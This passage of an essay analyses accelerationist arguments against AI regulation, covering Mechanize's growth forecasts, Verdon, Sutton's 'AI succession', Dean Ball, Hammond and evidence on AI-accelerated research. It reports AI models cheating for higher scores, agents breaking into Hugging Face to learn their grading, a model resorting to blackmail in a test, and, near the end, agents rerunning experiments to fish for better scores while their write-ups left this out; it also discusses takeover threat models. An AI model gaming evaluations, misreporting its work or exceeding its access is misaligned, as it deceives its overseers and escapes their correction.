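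Sacks cannot simply adopt this defence. His reasons were about the models and the companies, so they would fail if one company pulled far ahead, as he acknowledged. The defence is also much stronger for jobs and growth than for attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their reply to Thompson that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. For example, a hacker can use AI to attack a hospital now, even though the hospital may take ten years to reorganise around the technology.

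Rapid change in employment or productivity would count against the view that AI is an ordinary technology, even if no breakthrough in AI would. Narayanan and Kapoor are trying to build tests that give early warning of AI agents that could cause such change. They also accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

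## Accelerationists who expect AI to transform civilisation

Other accelerationists expect AI to do almost all human work, and some expect it to take over from humans altogether. They give different reasons for not restricting something so powerful because they expect different things to happen to people. The founders of Mechanize think people will live in luxury while machines do the work. Guillaume Verdon thinks people will merge with machines or fade away, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton wants humanity to accept AI as its successor. Dean Ball also expects superintelligence, but he wants governments to deal with its dangers as they appear.

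### A workforce that grows like capital

Mechanize sells AI developers simulated workplaces in which their models can practise. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) launched the company in April 2025. In *Mechanize, Inc*, they said its purpose was "the full automation of the economy" as soon as possible, and they counted all the world's wages, about $60 trillion a year, as its potential market.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), two of the founders, Erdil and Besiroglu, had already analysed how this might affect economic growth. They call growth "explosive" if world output rises by more than 30 per cent in a year, about ten times the usual rate. Output growing at 30 per cent a year increases tenfold in under nine years, compared with 78 years at 3 per cent.

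These accelerationists argue that investors can add machines but not people, so extra machines eventually have nobody to run them. In a standard model of the economy, doubling the machines raises output by only 23 per cent if the workforce stays the same, while doubling both doubles output. If AI can do any job, investors can add AI workers as easily as machines, and the size of the human population no longer limits the economy.

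New ideas would make growth faster still. Erdil and Besiroglu use one estimate that doubling research effort eventually raises American productivity by about 25 per cent, even as ideas get harder to find. Doubling the machines, workers and researchers together would then multiply output by 2.5. That leaves more than twice as much to invest, so the next doubling comes sooner. On this account, something similar happened for much of history, when more food supported more people, who had more ideas. It stopped around 1900, when families in richer countries began having fewer children.

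Growth could be explosive even without new ideas if AI workers were cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, a speed that would take roughly $15,000 of computing hardware to match. If an AI system could do an average American's job on that hardware, and people invested a fifth of their income, growth would just reach 30 per cent. But if each AI worker cost $150,000, growth would be only about 6 per cent by the same formula, and replacing worn-out chips would offset much of that. The forecast depends heavily on whether AI software can become as efficient as a brain.

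Explosive growth also depends on automation being complete. Suppose AI can do nine tenths of all work, but the last tenth is essential and still needs people. Once everyone has moved into those jobs, ten times as many people are doing them. Output can rise tenfold, but then it stops growing until people get better at the remaining work. Economists call this a Baumol effect, and it would turn explosive growth into a single large jump.

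Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation and explosive growth this century at about even. They say regulation could prevent this, but probably only if governments coordinated worldwide for a long time. They later made the stronger claim, with Barnett, that full automation is inevitable.

Erdil and Besiroglu did not expect AI to transform civilisation soon. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil's median estimate was that American growth would not pass 5 per cent for another 30 to 35 years or more. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he and Besiroglu put transformative AI in 2045 or later and said they thought a sudden explosion of machine intelligence was implausible. Many people who want to slow AI expect transformative AI much earlier.

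### Living without wages

Full automation would probably make wages collapse, perhaps below what a person needs to survive. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept this but still expect most people to be far better off, because people could live on investments, rent and government payments. They compare the future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 per cent of the workforce and citizens can retire at 50 on a pension of at least $5,700 a month. They argue that trillions of digital workers could put every human in the position of those citizens.

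They call a tenfold rise in output "a very conservative estimate". If tax revenue rose in proportion, they say, the United States could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. The arithmetic is right, since paying about 267 million adults that much would cost $40 trillion, roughly three quarters of what the federal government would collect if its revenue rose tenfold. But more than four fifths of federal revenue now comes from personal income and payroll taxes, which fall mostly on wages. If wages collapsed, Congress would have to tax capital instead, at a time when the owners of capital would be richer than ever.

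In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht describes a "thin veneer" view, on which governments and owners look after ordinary people because they need them as workers. Once governments and owners no longer need workers, they have no reason to pay for more than bare subsistence, if that. The gap between owners might widen too. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* points out that money now has trouble buying talent, which is one reason people without money can compete with those who have it. A rich person who could buy any amount of AI labour would not have that trouble.

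Barnett and colleagues reply that rich people have always wanted lower taxes and have mostly failed to get them. Social spending in developed countries has grown from less than a tenth of output in the early 20th century to between 15 and 35 per cent. Much of it goes to people who don't work, including very old people whose labour no employer needs. This is a good answer to the claim that only useful people get help.

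But pensioners vote, and the workers who pay for their pensions expect to become pensioners themselves. No democracy has yet tried to support nearly its whole population with taxes on a few companies. Barnett and colleagues' reassurance about people who own almost nothing also covers only citizens of rich democracies, and most of the world's people live elsewhere. The comparison with Qatar has another weakness. Qataris are comfortable because they control the police and the courts, and humans would be in the same position only as long as they controlled the machines.

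### Whether there will be time to fix mistakes

The founders of Mechanize think people will keep that control. They explain why in a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that nobody can predict what a trained AI will want. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected humans for having children but produced humans who like ice cream. They add that developers can test safety methods only on AI too weak to take over, and that the methods then have to work the first time on AI strong enough to do so.

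In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) answer that training is much more precise than evolution. Evolution can change a brain only through genes, which don't carry what an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in a neural network. They compare training to raising a child, who will very likely think charging interest is wrong if everyone around them does.

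Accelerationists who expect AI to transform civilisation doubt that it will go suddenly from weak to unstoppable. They expect a long period in which AI systems are about as hard to control as Microsoft, which nobody can easily shut down but which can't conquer the world. They think developers would notice and correct problems during that period.

But good behaviour during this period may not prove much. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* notes that AI systems may not attempt a takeover unless they know they can succeed. A system that would take over if it could might therefore behave well until it had the chance.

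Barnett and colleagues think that this reasoning could be used to condemn anybody. Someone who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but it is silly to assume so without some sign of a plot. They are right that years of good behaviour should count for something. But developers have seen bad behaviour too, and Barnett and colleagues accept that AI models cheat to get higher scores. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to learn how they were being graded. If developers get what they train for, as Barnett and colleagues believe, training that rewards high scores may produce systems that will do a great deal to get them.

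Yudkowsky and Soares list other examples, including a model that resorted to blackmail in a test. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail is a human behaviour and shows no alien motive. That is true but not very comforting, because humans with unchecked power have often treated other people terribly.

Their growth forecast also makes their safety argument harder to defend. Trillions of digital workers would leave less time to find and fix problems at one stage of AI before the next arrives. The founders can answer that they expect the change to take decades, but they started a company to make it happen sooner.

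### "Accelerate or die"

Verdon is less concerned with keeping humans comfortable. In a July 2026 interview on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, he predicted that people who stay as they are will gradually lose to whatever adapts faster, and will die out. He thinks others may redesign their genes with the help of AI, or join themselves to machines through wearable devices and implants. He also expects there to be machines with no connection to humans at all. He sums up the choice as "accelerate or die" and says he is "at peace" with the future he expects.

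He most wants intelligence to survive. He measures a civilisation's intelligence by multiplying the power it uses by the intelligence it gets from each watt, and he calls more of it "the ultimate good". He values ideas and genes as information that can persist into the future. He regards pleasure and pain as rough signals of whether a living thing is likely to survive, so he would rather measure survival itself.

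But most people don't value pleasure only as a sign that they will live longer. A prisoner who spends sixty years in misery has survived just as well as someone who spends them happily. A civilisation of machines that felt nothing could use as much energy and be as clever as one full of happy people. Truthdig quotes Verdon saying that e/acc wants to "spread the light of consciousness to the stars", so he does seem to care whether future minds have experiences, but his measure doesn't account for this.

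Some of Verdon's opponents are also willing to see humans replaced. Truthdig points out that Nick Bostrom and other leading thinkers about existential risk would welcome beings very different from humans. But Bostrom would consider it a catastrophe if the machines that replaced people were not conscious.

"Accelerate or die" also makes acceleration sound safer than Verdon's own account suggests. He told Hsu that when something changes very fast, it loses the information connecting it to what it was. A person who went through enough upgrades might survive only in the sense that a company survives after replacing its staff, products and name. People who accelerate may therefore lose much of what they hoped to save, though in a different way from people who stand still.

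Verdon has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at zero or close to it. One of his reasons is that today's models start up, do some work and shut down, with little or no tendency to preserve themselves. He is much more afraid of a single AI far ahead of all the others, and thinks that many systems of similar strength would keep one another in check.

Powerful rivals might keep one another in check, but such a balance protects them more than anyone else. The European powers of the late 19th century were closely matched, and they divided Africa among themselves. Verdon responds that everyone should own a personal AI that acts as an extension of its owner, so that ordinary people would be among the powers. This is hard to sustain because he also believes that slower competitors lose, and an owner who checks every decision will be slower than one who lets the AI decide. People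 could therefore hand over control even if no AI tried to take it.

He also told Hsu that people who dwell on disaster make it more likely, because they steer towards whatever they imagine. He has a point about some research, since a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses can leak one. But engineers usually build a better bridge when they imagine how it might collapse.

Verdon is more moderate in conversation than online. He told Hsu's colleagues that he had deliberately made his Beff Jezos persona extreme to pull opinion away from the views then dominant in the Bay Area. He now accepts that some central control may be useful if it is as simple as a central bank setting one interest rate, but he thinks "no regulation is best" until people understand how the technology works.

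### AI as humanity's successor

Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from rewards. He argued in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and should not resist it. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he gave four reasons for thinking that this will happen:

1. No government or other body can decide for humanity as a whole.
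2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings tend to gain the most resources and power.

Sutton concludes that AI, or AI-enhanced humans, will inevitably take over. He doesn't think this has to be a loss, because people can regard intelligent machines as their offspring and take pride in them. He expects intelligence to survive, in a universe where minds design new minds and no longer depend on biological reproduction.

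Sutton's fourth reason is the weakest. The cleverest people rarely run countries, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that power also depends on what someone has access to. He could answer that humans came to dominate chimpanzees, and that a small difference in ability may matter more over centuries than in one election. Even if he is right about what will happen, it does not follow that anyone should welcome it.

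The comparison with children is meant to fill that gap, but parents usually choose to have children and don't expect the children to kill them. Most people have not agreed to an AI successor, and one that arrived in the next few decades could cut their lives short. A defender of Sutton can reply that every generation leaves the world to people whose values it didn't choose. That is a good reply to someone who wants human values to stay the same for ever, but it doesn't address the worry about dying early.

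Some people who work on AI safety are also willing to let AI rule. Borretti (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Thought-Terminating Cliche*, writes that many of them share a vision with the people building AI, in which a superintelligence takes over the world for humanity's benefit. He says many will openly say they welcome this because AI will be "more moral" than people, though he is reporting his impression, not survey results. Unlike Sutton, these people want to be sure of the AI's values before it takes charge.

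### Superintelligence and a government that reacts

Dean Ball expects AI to change civilisation, but he doesn't want it to replace anyone. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, which gives advice on careers that do good, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 per cent. He also thought improved versions of existing models could solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers.

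Ball uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that is better than the best humans at every kind of thinking. Such a system would not be all-powerful, because it would still need laboratories, factories and machines, which take years to build or replace. Some of America's nuclear submarines, for example, will stay in service until the 2050s. He therefore doubts that AI could take over the world overnight.

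He also thinks an AI that wanted power would have little reason to use force, because war is expensive and destroys wealth. He says the most successful conquerors of modern times have been businesses. On this view, a power-seeking AI would get rich by selling people things they want.

The East India Company, a business that used its own army to conquer much of India, is an awkward case for Ball. He could correctly reply that modern governments don't let companies raise armies, but that reply works only if governments remain stronger than the AI. Trade also protects people only while they have something to sell, and that is less certain when AI can do every job better.

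Ball shares some of these worries. He can imagine a future in which a few people collect rents while the rest have little to do except look after one another. He thinks output will be much higher by 2040, but says this does not guarantee better lives. Some evidence suggests that early farmers were shorter and less healthy than the hunter-gatherers before them, though scholars dispute this. Ball also takes the danger of engineered pandemics seriously. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, he mocked the idea that the law already deals with that danger because the terrorist would be liable.

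He nevertheless opposes most proposals to regulate AI, because he thinks nobody knows enough yet and early rules are hard to undo. His example is continual learning, the ability to learn new skills after training. Developers might achieve it by letting a model consult an enormous record of its past work, or by letting it rewrite its own weights. A model that rewrote its weights could become dangerous after passing its safety tests, so a law that relied on tests before release might work for the first design but not the second. He is just as unsure about open models, which he has defended as a check on powerful companies but admits might be terrible.

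Ball wants governments to act early where a danger is already clear. Quantum computers will be able to break much of today's encryption, so he supports replacing it now, and he wants better defences against biological and cyber attacks. He opposed California's SB 1047. In September 2024, about a month after the bill's final amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasoned at length before answering. The model convinced Ball that serious risks might be close, and the next year he supported the narrower SB 53.

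Wiblin's main objection was that if a government waits until it can see a danger, it may have no time left to prepare. SB 53 shows how long preparation takes. It was a fairly uncontroversial law, yet its duties began only in January 2026, 16 months after the release of the model that helped change Ball's mind.

If AI came to do most AI research, a lot could happen in 16 months. Ball replies that a shortage of computing power will hold automated research back for at least five years, and that easy discoveries will run out. But he says he is very uncertain what would happen once AI could do all the research by itself. A government that only reacts would be least prepared for that case.

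He also says that being 60 or 70 per cent confident in a forecast is not enough to recommend policies that affect many people. That rule is sensible for large, permanent policies, but too strict for ones that impose little burden and that lawmakers can repeal, because leaving AI alone affects many people too.

Whether Ball is an accelerationist is debatable. He was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, whose first part is called "Accelerate AI Innovation", and he opposes most of the rules that safety advocates propose. But he supported a law on frontier models and has accused hardline accelerationists of denying how much AI will change the world. He calls himself "a regulation sceptic and techno-optimist". That description seems about right, because he objects mainly to governments acting before they understand the problem, and speed is not his goal.

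### Facts or values

Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, doubts that accelerationists and safety advocates are on opposite sides. In *Winning the power to lose* (2025), she argues that most people want the same things from AI, since "we all benefit from not being dead". If accelerationists get their way and have misjudged the danger, they will die with everybody else. If both sides do want the same things, their disagreement is mostly about facts, and both should want to know who is right.

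Much of the debate fits this description. Accelerationists often argue that AI will cure diseases and make people rich, but most safety advocates agree, so these hopes cannot explain their disagreement. Accelerationists also tend to think the risk of extinction is low, as a commenter on Grace's essay pointed out. Ball clearly fits the description, since he changed his mind about regulation when a new model changed his view of the facts.

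Other readers thought that Grace had underrated differences in values. Adam Kaufman wrote that some people would happily accept a 50 per cent chance of death for a 50 per cent chance of a superintelligence that serves human interests, while others would refuse a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of utopia. These people could want opposite policies even if they agreed on every probability.

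Matthew Barnett replied to Grace that his disagreements with safety advocates often come from differences in values. He gives weight to the people whom faster medical progress might save, and he doesn't particularly favour humans over AI. He thinks that AI systems able to make and pursue long-term plans would matter morally, even if their goals looked meaningless to humans. *Life after work*, which he co-wrote, promises each human "an army of tireless servants". This is difficult to reconcile with his view of AI's moral standing because, if he is right, those servants would have interests of their own.

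In *You Better Mechanize*, Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees with the company's founders about both facts and values. He thinks they are wrong to believe that AGI is far away and that its problems will be easy to solve. They also don't mind some outcomes that he minds very much.

One way to separate the two is to ask what each person would do if they believed AI had a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone. Ball would presumably support much stronger rules. Barnett would probably accept some delay, because he weighs extinction against medical progress. He has written that he probably would not cure ageing if doing so raised the risk of extinction by about 40 percentage points. Verdon is harder to predict, because by his measure human extinction is a loss only if it leaves less intelligence in the universe. One of Grace's commenters, who posts as lumpenspace, would not change course, because he defines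 doom as a universe without intelligence and thinks AI makes that less likely.

Even someone with those values who is willing to hand the future to AI should care a great deal about which AI receives it, and may want more time to work out which one should. Another commenter replied that the ancestors of humans would have done well to make their descendants kinder to apes, which people now use in laboratory experiments. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, similarly told Barnett that even if satisfying an AI's goals is valuable in itself, some AI civilisations could be many times better than others.

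## How the case against regulation depends on the forecast

Each of the accelerationists' arguments gets stronger or weaker depending on what people expect AI to become. Little is lost if regulation delays a slightly better spreadsheet, but if it delays a cure for cancer, people will die who could have been saved. An AI system that could find the cure might also help somebody design a virus, so the same forecast also makes it more dangerous to rush.

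| Argument | If AI is an ordinary technology | If AI transforms civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can steer AI | Weak | Stronger against a permanent ban, but not much stronger against a short delay |
| China will win the race | Weak | Much stronger against stopping alone, but an agreement is also worth more |
| Precaution blocks progress | Strong | Reverses for models whose mistakes nobody could undo |
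| Delay costs lives | Weak | Strong, but the risks of haste are larger too |
| Rules protect large companies | Strong | Weaker, because the rules can cover only a few rich developers |
| Rules concentrate power | Weak | Strong, but having no rules may concentrate power as well |
| Existing law is enough | Fairly strong | Weak |

Governments already regulate cars, medicines and power stations, so they can presumably regulate AI if it is an ordinary technology. The argument that regulation is futile is more plausible if AI is transformative, because few countries would permanently give up something so valuable. That counts against a permanent ban, but a country that delays AI by a few months loses very little of that value unless a rival is close behind.

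The argument about rivals depends even more on the forecast. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) points out that the belief that a transformation is coming itself creates pressure to reach it first. A government that thinks AI is like electricity can let another country lead for a year. If it thinks the first superintelligence will determine who runs the world, it will race even if it is mistaken. The forecast can therefore help cause the race that accelerationists cite as a reason for speed. It also makes an agreement between rival countries more valuable, since both would lose more if the race ended in disaster.

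If AI is an ordinary technology, trial and error suits it, because people can correct most mistakes. A developer that publishes the weights of a flawed model may help some scammers. If AI is transformative, the same developer may be releasing a weapon that nobody can withdraw, so it should test the model first.

The harm from delay changes most with the forecast. By the break-even calculation, a year's delay must reduce the risk of extinction by a hundred times as much if AI would end all death as if it would prevent 1 per cent of deaths. But hardly anyone fears extinction from a technology that would prevent only 1 per cent of deaths. Someone who raises their estimate of the benefits should therefore reconsider the risk too, and the forecast alone isn't enough to tell which is larger.

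Regulatory capture is a stronger objection to rules for ordinary products than to rules for a transformative technology. Rules for ordinary products would cover thousands of small companies and prevent little harm, so their main effect might be to help large companies. Companies have even more reason to capture the rules for a technology worth trillions of dollars, but lawmakers can limit those rules to a handful of developers, and preventing a catastrophe would justify some lost competition.

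The fear of concentrated power also depends on the forecast that AI will transform civilisation, since nobody could take over a country with ordinary software. If the forecast is right, this fear poses a problem for accelerationists who believe in free markets. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* points out that they oppose government interference because they fear tyranny, while many people in the AI industry think they are building something that could let one organisation govern the world. If it could, leaving the industry alone might produce the tyranny these accelerationists fear.

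The arguments about precaution, regulatory capture and existing law work best if AI is ordinary, while those about delay, rivalry and concentrated power need it to be transformative to have the most force. Anyone who makes all of these arguments at full strength is relying on two conflicting forecasts.

### The charge of inconsistency

Andreessen is the obvious target of this charge, since he has used most of the arguments himself. Written out in premises, it is:

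1. AI will be powerful enough to prevent a huge number of deaths and to let one country dominate others.
2. Anything that powerful could also do enormous harm, through misuse or accident.
3. A technology that could do enormous harm needs some rules of its own.
4. AI is only software and needs no rules of its own.

Anybody who accepts the first three has to reject the fourth.

Andreessen clearly holds the first premise. In his manifesto, he expects AI to fix causes of death including car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, according to TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto*. In his essay of June 2023, he called AI "quite possibly the most important—and best—thing our civilization has ever created", as Rachel Shin (2023) reported. He also wrote there, as quoted by Wladawsky-Berger, that the greatest risk of AI is that China rather than the West achieves global dominance in it. Yet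 the same month he said that AI was just "a technical development", according to Fortune. To be consistent, he has to deny the second premise or the third.

Andreessen's best-known answer is that AI has no aims. A machine can be immensely useful without wanting anything, as a power station is when it lights a city. This is a good reply to someone who infers from AI's power that it must have a will of its own. But the second premise covers only misuse and accidents, which don't require the machine to want anything. Nuclear power stations have no aims either, and governments regulate them more tightly than almost any other machine. Andreessen also concedes the second premise when he warns about China, because Chinese dominance in AI would be a threat only if AI is dangerous in the wrong hands.

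A better reply is that the benefits and the dangers may come from different systems. Software that stopped cars from crashing could save many of the roughly 1.2 million people who die on the roads each year, and nobody could use it to make a virus. So someone can expect great benefits from AI without thinking any single system is very dangerous. But pandemics are on Andreessen's list too, and a model that can help stop a virus may also be able to help someone make one. If only some systems are dangerous, that is a reason to regulate those systems, which Andreessen also opposes.

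In 2026 Andreessen has talked more about how slowly society changes. In April he argued that AI utopians and doomers both overestimate how fast change will come, because they overlook how messy a world of 8 billion people is (a16z, *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs*, 2026). In May he described AI as extending people's thinking more than replacing them (Andreessen and Rogan, *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*, 2026). In June he said that many of the largest barriers to progress are institutions rather than technology (Andreessen and Girishankar, *Beyond P(doom)*, 2026).

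This position is consistent and close to Narayanan and Kapoor's, but it weakens his claim that slowing AI is a form of murder. If hospitals and drug trials keep a cure from patients, a month of safety tests on a new model would hardly delay it further. He would have a much better case against the older rules that slow hospitals and drug trials.

Accelerationists as a group can also argue in their defence that allies need to share only a conclusion. Some people oppose a new airport because of the noise and others because of the cost, and they don't contradict each other. In the same way, Sacks can think AI is a competitive but manageable market while the founders of Mechanize expect it to do everybody's job.

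Accelerationists who disagree about whether AI will transform civilisation could together argue that the forecast doesn't matter. On this argument, special rules are unnecessary if AI is ordinary and would cause too many deaths if it is transformative, so there should be none in either case. The argument is valid, but each half has to be true under its own forecast, so each must take both the benefits and the risks of AI from that forecast.

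Suppose a rule requires six months of tests for the most capable models. The numbers are invented, and only their relative size matters.

| | If AI is ordinary | If AI is transformative |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits lost through the delay | 1 | 100 |
| Harm that the tests prevent | 0.5 | 150 |

The rule is slightly bad if AI is ordinary and very good if AI is transformative. It looks terrible only if you combine the lost benefits from the right-hand column (100) with the prevented harm from the left-hand one (0.5). Someone who gives transformation a 10 per cent chance would expect the rule to lose 10.9 in benefits and prevent 15.45 of harm, and should support it. They should also support it at any other chance above about 1 per cent.

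But if the tests would prevent only 80 in a transformed world, the rule is bad under both forecasts and the accelerationist coalition is right. The dispute is therefore about how much harm a rule would prevent if AI is transformative, and calling AI mere software does not answer that question.

### People who share a forecast and disagree about policy

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects AI to change civilisation but fits neither side of the debate about speed. In his "Ninety-five theses" on AI, written before the 2024 election, he predicted that AI progress would accelerate and called superintelligence inherently dangerous to create. He wanted the government to watch frontier developers closely, with safety tests and disclosures for training runs that cost more than $100 million, but he wanted deregulation almost everywhere else.

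Hammond thinks the main barriers to using AI are in old laws written for a different economy. He also argues against simply relying on those laws. Lawmakers set rules and penalties on the assumption that many violations go unnoticed, so if AI made enforcement nearly perfect, the same laws would become much stricter without anybody voting for it. People tolerate a speed limit partly because the police catch few of the drivers who slightly exceed it, and it would feel like a different law if cameras fined all of them. An accelerationist who says that existing law is enough may therefore get far more regulation than they wanted.

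Hammond also rejects the idea that the law should regulate uses of AI and leave models alone. He says regulating uses sounds friendlier to the market but often reaches much further, as the EU's AI Act does, because nearly every business uses software. A threshold based on computing power affects only a few companies. On regulatory capture, he argues that tests and disclosures cost little next to a $100 million training run, so they are no real barrier to anyone who can afford one.

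Readers can accept his case for oversight without sharing his forecast. Someone who doubts that AGI is near can still see the value of monitoring a few companies in case it is. In the terms of the table above, very little is lost under this rule if AI is ordinary, which makes it easier to justify than a pause.

Hammond thinks accelerating versus decelerating is a false choice. He compares innovation to a search along branching paths, where the choice of path matters more than the speed, though moving faster leaves less time to change paths. In his view the spread of AI is inevitable but superintelligence is not, because only two or three American companies were racing to build it and they had considerable freedom to decide what to do next.

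Accelerationists can object that his "temporary" threshold may become a permanent agency with growing powers. Another problem is how long his oversight would work. He expected the gap between closed and open models to grow, but at the end of 2026 the best open models are only some months behind. Watching a few frontier developers would therefore give other people only months to prepare before a dangerous ability became widely available, unless the rules also covered whoever published a model with that ability.

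Other people who expect superintelligence oppose a pause. The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, accepts that AI poses an existential risk but argues that never building superintelligence would be worse. On this account, AI advances because chips improve and investors keep spending more. A pause would scare off investors, and their money would be hard to bring back, leaving only the slow improvement of chips to drive progress.

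A long pause in AI development could cause a financial crash, but that would delay superintelligence, not prevent it. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, it still grows a hundredfold in a little over 13 years. This argument against a pause also applies only if the pause is long enough to cause a crash. Investors in medicine accept years of trials for each drug, so a few weeks of testing would probably not drive investors out of AI.

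### Dean Ball and the guardrails

Ball is the clearest case of someone with accelerationist sympathies who became more supportive of regulation as AI improved. He had already come round to supporting California's SB 53, and in May 2026 he went further. In *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren’t Doing Nearly Enough* (2026), a New York Times article, he and President Biden's former AI adviser Ben Buchanan warned that AI has become powerful enough to pose immediate risks to national security. They called for tighter controls on chip exports and mandatory safety audits of frontier models, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

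Compact reports that many of Ball's former allies in e/acc denounced him as a turncoat. The accusation is unfair, because Ball still opposes nearly all AI regulation and had always said that governments should act where a danger is clear. He changed his mind about whether the danger was clear. Export controls are also meant to slow China, a goal many accelerationists support.

Ball hasn't resolved the tension about power that Compact describes. He told the magazine that he doesn't think AI is likely to produce a single world power, and that the best precedent is the Industrial Revolution. It remade the world in ways nobody predicted, and much of the change was imposed on people, but it ended well. He added that a reasonable person at the time would not have been crazy to oppose it. If AI follows that precedent, the eventual good outcome will be little comfort to people who live through only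 the first fifty years.

### What AI can do

The evidence determines how much weight each column of the first table deserves. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims behind the transformation forecast: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will then rapidly change the world. He adds that each claim combines a direction with a speed, so AI could be heading towards all three outcomes and still take decades to reach them.

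Mathematics gives some of the clearest evidence of what AI can do. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils. That score was enough for a gold medal. AI has since solved research problems that mathematicians had left open.

These results show that AI can do difficult and original reasoning, but they come from a subject that suits AI unusually well. A computer can check a proof line by line, unlike a business plan or a peace treaty. An AI system can therefore try thousands of approaches to a proof and discard the failures.

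The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, covers a wider range of work. They gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, such as design and data analysis, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. Newer models have scored much higher.

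That improvement is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI has stopped getting better at practical work. But a freelance project has a clear brief and a finished product, and much of the work in an ordinary job has neither. The index also leaves out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team. And a client whose AI agent sometimes fails still has to check every result.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the daily work of her employer, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its own index of AI abilities. Epoch's work is not typical of the economy, but even the models that lead on tests of ability apparently still can't do it reliably.

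### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The transformation forecast depends most on the first of Williams's claims, because AI that improved itself could soon overcome weaknesses like these. The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Between August and October 2026, its researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

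The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. What took a year at the old pace would take almost 11 months at the low end and about four at the high end. Including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. Much of the data comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI has improved fastest.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. The commercial reason is understandable, but the redactions also keep lawmakers from seeing much of the best evidence about which forecast is right. A disclosure rule would help lawmakers under either forecast, and people who are confident that AI is an ordinary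 technology should expect the disclosures to support their view.

If the central estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power for training. If each used to supply half of it, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double (½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2).

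Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, discoveries increase with the square root of the researchers' work if computing power stays the same, so tripling discoveries takes nine times the work. Easy ideas run out as well. Allowing for this and for the uncertainty, she suggests that AI may be making researchers about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff put the figure at about twelve.

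The staff's estimate is weak support because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In an experiment METR published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. Cotra's result also depends heavily on its starting figure. If Anthropic's pace has risen by a factor of 1.4, the same calculation gives a factor of 1.8 for methods and only about 3 for the researchers' work, before allowing for easy ideas running out.

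Cotra writes in her subtitle that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, implies superintelligence within a year. She is right to call it naive. The historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal production and predicted in 1909 that progress would approach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025, as Fisher and Severini recount. Still, METR looked for obstacles and found no obvious one that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This counts somewhat against Ball's expectation that a shortage of computing power would hold automated research back for at least five years.

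Epoch AI's October 2026 test gave a much less dramatic result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether an AI agent could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access. Neither model had seen the human method, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

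Fable 5 failed to improve on the starting point. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but its approach made training much slower, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15 per cent. Sol also seemed to have copied older methods. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got a better score by chance, and Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups barely mentioned this or left it out, so a human researcher would have had to check everything.

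Two newer models, which had probably learned of the human method in training, did better but still failed to match it. This suggests that they have trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, draws a similar conclusion from two case studies. It warns that most tests of automated research use tasks whose success is easy to verify, while real research often has no easy way to verify success.

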